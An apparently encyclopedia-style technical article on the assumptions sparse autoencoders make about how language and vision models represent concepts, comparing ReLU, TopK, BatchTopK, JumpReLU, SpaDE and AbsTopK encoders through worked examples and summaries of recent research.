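# Assumptions built into sparse autoencoders about how models represent concepts

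## How a sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its output. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the larger model. The autoencoder takes a copy of the model's internal state at one point, rewrites it as a short list of entries from a large learned dictionary, and rebuilds the state from that list as closely as it can. If each entry stands for one recognisable thing (a country, a noun, the end of a quotation), the list is a readable description of the state.

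How well a sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations depends on how the model stores information. The autoencoder's design fixes several assumptions about this before training begins.

### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation, x. Interpreting x one number at a time, by finding out what each neuron responds to, mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that a single neuron in a one-layer language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

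Sparse autoencoders rest on a different guess about where the meaning sits. The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) holds that a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the directions of all the concepts present at a token add up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be roughly

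x ≈ a₁·(country) + a₂·(North America) + a₃·(starts with C) + a₄·(noun)

where each name in brackets is a fixed vector and each a is a positive number for how strongly that property is present. A property that the model itself represents in this way is a feature. The model may have directions for a vast number of features, but at any one token only a few of them have a non-zero a.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) splits the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction. The hypothesis concerns only how the model stores features, which may be complex functions of the text. For example, a model may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out whether "Canada" refers to the country or to its hockey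 team.

The best-known evidence that models represent concepts as directions that add together comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a vision model. They added its representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its representation of one picture containing both. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together, but not for the raw pixels. Elhage and colleagues also argue from the architecture that a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a later neuron needs only one step to pick out a feature stored as a direction.

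*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version says that directions are the best representation of all concepts, and the weak version says that this holds for only some concepts. The survey finds support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including concepts that seem to lie on curves.

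### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If a model has more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with n, so a high-dimensional space can hold far more than n of them.

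Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause what they call interference. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. Rare features seldom occur together, so there is little interference, and the network can filter out much of what remains with a nonlinearity. *Emergent phases of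 superposition* (2026) explains that, in a version of this model where all features matter equally, the directions can stay perpendicular if there are no more represented features than dimensions, but must overlap if there are more.

Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but other causes can too. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.

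If superposition holds, reading an activation means using its n numbers to solve for the strengths of many more than n features, so infinitely many combinations fit. Getting a usable answer requires assuming that most of the strengths are zero, and even then the exact problem is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Sparse autoencoders find an approximate solution with relatively little computation.

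### The equations

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an estimate x̂ of the activation:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b_d

The code has one entry for each latent, which is a unit of the autoencoder. Researchers hope that latents match the model's features, but the two are distinct. W has one row for each latent, and the dot product of that row with x is large when x points the same way as the row. The bias b shifts the result up or down. The function g then sets most of the entries to zero, and a latent is active at a token if its entry is nonzero.

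The decoder matrix D has one column for each latent. That column is the latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its entry in z, adds the results, and adds a constant offset b_d. The row of W used to compute a latent's entry in z and the latent's column of D are separate parameters, so they can come to point in different directions during training.

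Training adjusts W, D and the biases to make the following loss small, summed over a great many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. R(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts relative to the error. The loss does not measure whether a latent is meaningful, so researchers interpret each latent after training by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they share.

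The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed activations of 512 numbers with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, trained on 8 billion activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. At that size, many latents tend to stop firing. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90% of latents when they took no countermeasures, so some training recipes add a term to the loss to make these latents fire again.

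### Four encoders

The versions in common use share the linear decoder and differ mainly in g and R.

The early autoencoders for language models, including those of Bricken and colleagues, use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For R they use the L1 norm, the sum of the entries of z. Ideally, R would penalise the number of active latents, which researchers call L0, but a tiny change in z almost never changes that number, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L1 does provide one, but it also causes shrinkage. The penalty falls whenever an active latent becomes weaker, so the code systematically understates how strongly things are present. Halving every entry of z and doubling every column of D would also halve the penalty without changing x̂, so designers usually fix the length of each column at 1.

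*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, outputs zero below it, and passes the full value through above it. This separates detecting whether something is present from measuring how much of it there is, and the shrinkage goes away. The paper uses L0 itself for R. L0 is a count, so it is still difficult to train on directly. The training method therefore estimates how the *average* loss would change if a threshold moved, using the activations that fall in a narrow window around that threshold.

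In Gao and colleagues' TopK method, the encoder keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. Choosing k sets L0 directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty and consists only of the squared error.

BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens. With 4,096 tokens in a batch and k = 32, it keeps the 4,096 × 32 largest entries across the batch, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that this number ranged from one to more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all latents, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in the batch. On two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0.

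### A worked example

Take activations with two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8)

Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and here d₂ and d₃ overlap heavily. Let the rows of W equal these directions and set all biases to zero. Suppose the model produced x = (3, 1) by adding 3 of d₁ and 1 of d₂. The dot products of x with the three directions are 3, 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into the code (3, 1, 0), which reconstructs x exactly. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 3, so the code is (3, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 0), and the squared error is 1.

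An L1 penalty would keep ReLU from reconstructing the activation exactly. With λ = 1, the exact code has an error of 0 and a penalty of 4, for a total loss of 4. The weaker code (2.5, 0.5, 0) has an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 3, for a total of 3.5. Training minimizes this total, so it pushes the autoencoder toward the weaker code, an effect called shrinkage.

ReLU does worse than TopK on x = (0, 2), an activation that contains 2 of d₂ and nothing else. The products are 0, 2 and 1.6. The 1.6 is entirely interference, but ReLU keeps it, so the reconstruction overshoots, with a squared error of 2.56. TopK with k = 1 discards the 1.6 and reconstructs the activation exactly.

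| Encoder | Code for (3, 1) | Squared error | Code for (0, 2) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | (3, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 2, 1.6) | 2.56 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| BatchTopK, 1.5 per token over this pair | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 2, 1.6) | 2.56 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.5 and 1.7 | (3, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |

BatchTopK keeps the right number of latents for the pair, three, but one of them is the interference, because 1.6 is larger than the genuine 1. A real BatchTopK autoencoder might do better, since training would adjust the weights. JumpReLU gives the right result for the pair because its third latent has a higher threshold. But it gives the wrong result for an activation made of 2 of d₃, which is (−1.2, 1.6). There the second latent registers 1.6 of interference, and any threshold high enough to block it would also block the genuine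 1 in (3, 1), so with this W no choice of thresholds works for all three activations.

### From sparse coding to language models

Sparse coding, a slower method that predates today's sparse autoencoders, would handle that third activation. It fixes the dictionary and searches, for each activation separately, for the sparse code that rebuilds it best. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a dictionary from which a few elements at a time could rebuild patches of natural images. The elements they found resembled the patterns that simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined dictionaries with more elements than input dimensions, the case that matters under superposition.

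Researchers then applied the method to language. In the history that Klindt and colleagues compile, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2015 and asked people to spot the odd word out in lists drawn from single dimensions. People succeeded 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, an early transformer language model, in 2021, and Bricken and colleagues followed with sparse autoencoders in 2023.

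Bricken and colleagues first tried several classic search methods, then settled on a one-layer encoder for two reasons. It can handle billions of activations because it encodes each one in a single pass. They also worried that a search might be "too strong" and find features that the model itself cannot extract, whereas an encoder built much like one of the model's own layers should be about as capable as the model.

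The shortcut leaves a difference between the code that the encoder produces and the best sparse code available, which researchers call the amortization gap (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats the near-linear encoder as too weak even when the dictionary is correct, and replaces it with one that revises its code over five rounds, so that each latent's value can depend on the others. It is hard to judge whether the near-linear encoder is too weak without knowing how much of its own superposed information a model can read.

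Two variants of the sparse autoencoder are common in current work. A transcoder uses a sparse code to predict the output of one of the model's components from that component's input. A crosscoder uses a single sparse code to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. Both keep the one-layer encoder, the sparse code and the linear decoder, so they also keep the assumptions built into those parts.

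### What the design takes for granted

Each part of the design suits some ways of storing concepts and not others. The clearest case is the linear decoder, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces directly to the linear representation hypothesis. The loss carries a less visible assumption. It adds up one term per token, so training ignores whether two tokens come from the same sentence or from different books. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that minimising the BatchTopK loss is equivalent to assuming that every token's code is drawn independently from one distribution and that, for a given number of active latents, every combination of latents is equally likely. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of g limits which concepts a latent can isolate.

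A sparse autoencoder's assumptions are conditions that would have to hold for its latents to match the model's features, and are not in themselves claims about the model. An autoencoder with k = 32 activates 32 latents at every token because someone chose that setting, so the count doesn't show that the model represents 32 things at a time. Similarly, the autoencoder returns a sum of directions for any vector, even one that did not arise as such a sum.

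An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation accurately without recovering the directions the model used. In the worked example, the code (3.75, 0, 1.25) also rebuilds (3, 1) exactly with two latents, although the model had used d₁ and d₂. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent and rebuild them all perfectly with k = 1, while revealing no structure.

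People can use a sparse autoencoder without believing everything it presupposes. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several. The presuppositions start to matter when someone treats a latent as a finding about the model, for instance by taking its failure to activate as proof that a concept is absent.

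| Design choice | What it presupposes about the model |
|---|---|
| Linear decoder | Features are directions, and their contributions add |
| One-layer encoder | A weighted sum and a cutoff are enough to detect a feature, despite interference |
| Non-negative code | A feature is absent or present to some degree; its opposite is a separate feature |
| Sparsity target | Few features are present at once, and the chosen L0 is close to their true number |
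| Per-token budget (TopK) | Every token carries the same number of features |
| Loss summed over tokens | Each token stands alone; the preceding text says nothing about which features come next |
| One direction per latent | Each feature is one-dimensional, and does not need a plane or a curve |

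## What kinds of concept each encoder can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues examined which concepts a single latent can isolate under each encoder, whereas researchers usually rank encoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0. The function g determines the shape of the region where a latent is active, and a latent can isolate a concept only if that concept's activations fit that shape.

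### The encoder as a projection

Write v = Wx + b for the weighted sums, one for each latent. ReLU and TopK both replace v with the nearest vector in a permitted set S:

g(v) = the vector π in S for which ‖π − v‖² is smallest

Mathematicians call this a projection onto S. For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, S contains only the ones with at most k positive entries. In the earlier example, ReLU's code (3, 1, 0) and TopK's code (3, 0, 0) are each the nearest vector to v = (3, 1, −1) in that encoder's own S. JumpReLU combines a ReLU shifted by the latent's threshold with a step that adds the threshold back wherever the weighted sum exceeds it. This on-or-off step amounts to a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

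Classical sparse coding can use any sparse code that fits the activation. A sparse autoencoder minimizes the same kind of loss, but it can use only the codes its encoder produces by taking weighted sums of the activation and projecting them onto a set S. Changing S therefore changes the optimization problem, and Hindupur and colleagues conclude that encoders with different sets are not interchangeable.

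The set also determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. Under ReLU, latent i is active where wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, where wᵢ is row i of W. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat.

Under TopK, a latent is active if its weighted sum is among the k largest, so its receptive field also depends on the other latents. Without bias terms, doubling x doubles every weighted sum and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the receptive field is a set of wedges that start at the origin and widen without end. TopK encoders usually subtract a learned offset from x first, which moves the tip of the wedges to that offset.

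A latent is monosemantic only if its receptive field covers one concept's activations and excludes those of all others. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, the concept must be linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide it from everything else. With TopK, the concept must occupy a range of angles that no other concept shares. TopK also assumes that all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions, which Hindupur and colleagues tested separately with clusters of different dimension.

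### Three magnitudes on one line

Suppose a model stores three concepts along a single direction u, with activations at u, 2u and 3u. At magnitude m, a ReLU latent's weighted sum is am + b, where a is the dot product of its row of W with u and b is its bias. A latent with a = 1 and b = −2.5 is active only for the third concept, and one with a = −1 and b = 1.5 is active only for the first. No ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active only for the second, because am + b always rises, always falls or stays constant as m grows, so a latent that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3.

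TopK without an offset does worse. The three activations lie in the same direction from the origin, so a latent that is active for one of them is active for all three. An offset away from the line through them would put them in different directions and allow TopK to distinguish them.

All three concepts lie along a direction, but an encoder that measures directions cannot give each its own latent. Hindupur and colleagues see this as a challenge to the usual justification for ReLU autoencoders, that they follow from the linear representation hypothesis. Small recurrent networks can store information by magnitude, so the example isn't purely hypothetical.

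### Six clusters in a plane

Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on six round clusters of points in a plane, each representing one concept. The centres lie 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distance 1 and distance 3. The three outer centres form a triangle that encloses the inner clusters, so a straight line can separate any outer cluster from the other five, but it can't do this for an inner cluster.

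Each autoencoder had 128 latents, and each latent was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's active points that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's points at which the latent is active). ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 of 1 for the linearly separable concept and at most 0.5 for the other.

A latent that is active on an entire inner cluster and both of its outer neighbours has an F1 of 0.5. Geometry would allow an F1 of about 0.67, because a line tilted by 30 degrees can take in an inner cluster and only one neighbour. Half-space receptive fields therefore rule out a perfect latent, but the ceiling of 0.5 also depends on which latents training produced.

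TopK should have done well here, because the six clusters lie at six different angles. But its latents had similar, mediocre scores on both concepts, although the best single latent captured the separable concept well. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that variation between latents may be responsible. The settings may also have contributed, because the smallest k they tried was 4, although each point belongs to only one cluster. With many latents active, TopK used two of them as coordinate axes for the whole plane, which gives excellent reconstructions but does not separate the clusters.

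### An encoder based on distance

To handle concepts that no flat boundary can divide from the rest, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, short for sparsemax distance encoder. Each latent has a prototype pᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder measures how far the activation is from it:

vᵢ = −λ‖x − pᵢ‖²

A function called sparsemax then projects v onto the set of vectors whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. Such a vector can have one positive entry or many, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Training also sets λ, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

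In the three-magnitude example, with prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, an input of magnitude 2 gives v = (−1, 0, −1) and the code (0, 1, 0), so the middle concept has its own latent. An input of magnitude 2.25 gives the code (0, 0.75, 0.25), and weighting the prototypes by these values recovers the input, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25.

The squared distance ‖x − pᵢ‖² expands to ‖x‖² − 2pᵢ·x + ‖pᵢ‖². The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, and adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change the output of sparsemax, so that term drops out. This leaves each latent with the score 2λpᵢ·x − λ‖pᵢ‖², which is a weighted sum of the inputs minus a penalty that grows with the prototype's distance from the origin. The improvement comes from this penalty. Without it, the prototype at 3 would have the highest score at every positive magnitude.

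The penalty R(z) sums the squared distances from x to the prototypes, weighted by the code, so training pulls active prototypes towards the data. On the six clusters, the best SpaDE latents reached an F1 of 1 for both concepts. SpaDE also split one cluster into two subgroups, although the data had no such division.

Hindupur and colleagues then tested the encoders on activations from trained networks. They trained a two-layer transformer on strings from an artificial, English-like grammar and treated each part of speech as a concept. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech, so no one setting suited them all. SpaDE kept the settings chosen on the synthetic clusters, while the other encoders' scores were the best from a sweep of settings, so tuning doesn't explain the difference.

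The last test used DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the most monosemantic latents in every class, and reached an F1 of 1 for four classes: tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. It also learned latents for parts of objects, such as fins, church windows and dogs' snouts. But the autoencoders had only 200 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, so the experiment did not test dictionaries with more latents than dimensions, which superposition calls for.

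| Encoder | Receptive field | Magnitudes (1, 2, 3) that one latent can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | 1 and 3 |
| TopK, no offset | Wedges from the origin | None |
| SpaDE | Region around a prototype | 1, 2 and 3 |

SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts. If two concepts overlap in activation space, their latents may still fire together. SpaDE's latents can also become too narrow if training enforces sparsity too strongly.

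A larger limitation is that Hindupur and colleagues used only mutually exclusive concepts in all of these experiments: a point belongs to one cluster, a word has one part of speech, and a photograph shows one class. Concepts can also overlap, as in the token "Canada", which is a noun, a country and a word that starts with C. If ten such features can each be on or off along perpendicular directions, the activations form 1,024 clusters, one for each combination. A ReLU latent can isolate any one feature with a single flat boundary, because the other nine do not affect its weighted sum. A latent tied to a location is more likely to pick out particular combinations. Hindupur and colleagues maintain that their argument about receptive fields still holds when concepts overlap, but their experiments favour an encoder based on location and do not show how it would perform on sums of many features.

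### Concepts that take several latents

A concept may still be easy to read from the code even if no single latent isolates it. In the example of three magnitudes, if one ReLU latent is active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, both are active only at magnitude 2.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) gives conditions for when such combinations succeed, based on the convex hull of a set of points, which in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. One ReLU latent can isolate a concept if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of all other activations. A group of latents that must all be active can isolate it under the weaker condition that no other activations lie in or right up against the concept's hull. Magnitude 2 lies between 1 and 3, so isolating it requires a group of latents.

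In experiments on two-dimensional clusters, Zhang and colleagues examined a cluster surrounded by others. The best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. With TopK, using three latents instead of one raised F1 from 0.441 to 0.958.

They also found that a single latent can score low for reasons other than the concept's geometry. One ReLU autoencoder's best latent scored only 0.475 on a cluster that a single half-space can isolate perfectly, while three latents together scored 0.996. Training had not produced a latent with the right boundary. The same could have happened with the grammar and the photographs, so differences in F1 across those concepts are only indirect evidence of how separable they are.

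Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on 15 concepts, using embeddings (vectors that summarize a whole input) of photographs and Yelp reviews. For 13 of the concepts, the best ReLU score came from a group of latents. For 12 of the 15, the best score under either encoder came from a single TopK latent. Their explanation is that the boundaries of a TopK latent's receptive field depend on all the latents that can outrank it, so a single latent can have a complicated region. TopK did better here than on the six clusters Hindupur and colleagues tested, and the result fits the geometric argument more closely.

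### One latent for two opposites

All of these encoders, including SpaDE, produce codes without negative entries. If a model represents gender as a position along one axis, with "man" towards one end and "woman" towards the other, the autoencoder needs two latents with opposite directions to cover it.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace this to the sparsity penalty. They derive the common encoders from a single step of an iterative sparse-coding algorithm. It starts from a code of zeros, changes the code in the direction that most reduces the reconstruction error, and then applies a correction that depends on the penalty. If negative entries are also forbidden, an L1 penalty leads to ReLU, an L0 penalty to JumpReLU, and a limit of k active latents to TopK.

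Like TopK, AbsTopK keeps at most k entries, but it chooses those with the largest absolute values and allows them to be negative. For v = (3, 1, −4) and k = 1, TopK returns (3, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (0, 0, −4). A latent's receptive field can therefore include both ends of its direction. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman" and found a latent that was positive for one word and negative for the other.

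Among autoencoders trained on four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. The latents were also used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when steered with AbsTopK than with TopK. Steering lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.7 to 2.5 points less with AbsTopK than with TopK.

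Better reconstruction by AbsTopK is weak evidence that models store opposite concepts on shared axes. An AbsTopK autoencoder with n latents can compute exactly what a TopK autoencoder computes with 2n latents arranged in opposite pairs. At equal size, AbsTopK therefore has twice as many directions to choose from, whether or not opposite directions represent opposite concepts.

Signed latents can also combine unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues' toy network sometimes stored two unrelated features in opposite directions, and a signed latent along that line would represent one when positive and the other when negative. An encoder that allows negative entries assumes that opposite directions have opposite meanings, instead of assuming that they are separate features.

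### Storing features and reading them out

When many features are present at once, the one-layer encoder has to detect each of them despite interference from the rest. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means only that features are stored as directions that add up to the activation. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a reading vector, whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within some error ε.

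The direction that stores a feature and the vector that reads it can differ. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction, so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy". The vector (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". This is one reason an autoencoder's encoder rows and decoder columns may legitimately point in different directions.

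With many more features than dimensions, no set of reading vectors removes all interference. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a model needs to store m features, of which at most k are active at a time, if the read-out must work for every combination of active features. Earlier results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if a nonlinear search recovers the features. Garg and colleagues proved that linear reading needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k² log m dimensions are enough.

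The number of dimensions grows with k² because interference adds up. Among a great many features, some set of k will all interfere with another feature with the same sign, so keeping the total below ε requires each overlap to stay below about ε/k. The number of dimensions needed for m directions with overlaps that small grows as (log m)/(ε/k)², which equals (k² log m)/ε².

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. For this example, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and 20,000 for linear reading. A typical language model's activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. Both figures were calculated with the formulas' unknown constants set to 1, so they indicate the size of the gap and not actual thresholds.

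Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to a ReLU encoder, even though it is not quite linear. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if a latent's output separates "present" from "absent" for a feature that is either on or off, a cutoff on the weighted sum would also separate them. Their proof does not cover TopK, where the cutoff changes with the other latents' weighted sums.

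The requirement that every combination must work is strict. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one fixed set of active features with random directions. Interference from random directions mostly cancels, so its typical size grows with the square root of k rather than k. About k log m dimensions are then enough for linear reading to succeed with high probability.

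| Read-out | Dimensions needed | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear search | About k log(m/k) suffice | Every combination |
| Linear | At least about (k²/log k) log(m/k); about k² log m suffice | Every combination |
| Linear, random directions | About k log m suffice | A given combination, with high probability |

The constants still matter. Without noise, Vompa's condition is d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ), where δ is the probability of failure. For a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 26 active features, and meeting the condition for 100 would take about 15,300. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real model may need fewer dimensions. However, related features in a real model may have similar directions, which the assumption of random directions excludes.

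Whether these limits count against the one-layer encoder depends on what features the model itself can use. If the next layer can use only linearly accessible features, a feature that takes a search to recover is of no immediate use to the model, which would support Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple encoder. Vompa argues that a transformer could refine its estimates over several layers and so use features that no single weighted sum recovers, but calls the connection to real language models speculative.

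### Unfamiliar combinations of features

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, whereas a search finds the features in each activation separately. The amortization gap between them should therefore widen when familiar features appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests this on synthetic activations whose true features and directions are known.

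The experimenters withheld some combinations of features during training. With three features, for example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. Feature 1 then never appears without feature 2, so an encoder can reduce its error by treating signs of feature 2 as evidence for feature 1. This shortcut fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3. They trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5, then tested it on the withheld combinations.

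The search used FISTA, an algorithm that starts from a code of zeros and alternates between reducing the reconstruction error and shrinking small entries to zero. Given the true dictionary, it led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so superposition doesn't make the problem unsolvable. The autoencoders' codes offered no consistent advantage over a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations, even with more training data.

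The experimenters also tried keeping each autoencoder's learned dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. Recovery of the true features barely improved, so the main fault lay in the dictionary rather than the encoder. Many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong, and no search can find the right code with the wrong directions.

The encoder could still be part of the problem, because an autoencoder learns its encoder and dictionary together. A weak encoder could lead training to a poor dictionary, which replacing the encoder afterwards wouldn't fix. Classical dictionary learning, which uses FISTA throughout training, gives results consistent with this at small scale. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. But with 5,000 features its dictionary was also poor, so a stronger search during training isn't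 enough by itself.

The differences were small on real language models. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares the methods on eight text-classification tasks. On Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.4% for dictionary learning with FISTA and 92.2% for both the sparse autoencoder and the linear probe. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 95.8% for dictionary learning, 95.6% for the probe and 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder. Neither these tasks nor any public benchmark for natural text holds out combinations of concepts from training, so the evidence on unfamiliar combinations comes only from synthetic data.

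Vompa trained the dictionary together with a stronger encoder. The encoder starts from a TopK code, finds what the reconstruction missed, corrects all the entries, keeps the k largest, and repeats. On CLIP, a vision model, 16 rounds raised the share of variance that the autoencoder explained from 70% to 76%. On Qwen3-4B, the same procedure did not improve reconstruction, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.132, compared with 0.100 for plain TopK. Matching pursuit, which finds one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before looking for the next, raised the loss by 0.041. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to the distribution of feature strengths in language models, where a few very strong features can hide weaker ones until the encoder subtracts the strong ones.

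## A fixed number of active features for every token

A TopK encoder with k = 32 uses 32 latents to represent each token, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. This suits a model in which every token carries the same number of features and every concept occupies the same number of dimensions.

Suppose that features have nearly perpendicular directions. The comma's activation contains one feature, at strength 3, and the term's contains four, at strengths 3, 2, 1 and 1. With k = 2, the encoder drops the term's two weakest features, which gives a squared error of about 2. For the comma, the encoder also keeps the latent with the next-largest weighted sum, even if that sum is only interference.

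Implementations usually set negative entries to zero as well, so a token can have fewer than k active latents, though this matters only when k is large. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, ran a few sample texts through a small language model and found that TopK activated exactly k latents for every k from 20 to 320, but often fewer than k at 640.

The token that most clearly needs few latents is the marker that opens a text in GPT-2. Nothing comes before it, so its activation is always the same, and a single latent could store it. TopK still activates as many latents for it as for any other token. When Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK to let this number vary, these markers formed a separate peak at the low end of the distribution.

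### Five clusters of different dimension

Hindupur and colleagues tested the condition about dimensions on five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, with each cluster representing one concept. The clusters had similar total variance, spread evenly over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. Each cluster's error is given as a share of its total variance, so an autoencoder that always returned the cluster's centre would have an error of 100%.

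TopK's error for a cluster fell below 20% only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, that took k = 8. No single k suits all five clusters, because a value large enough for the last one activates more than 126 latents for points that six numbers can describe. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, SpaDE, the distance-based encoder, activated almost exactly as many latents as each cluster had dimensions.

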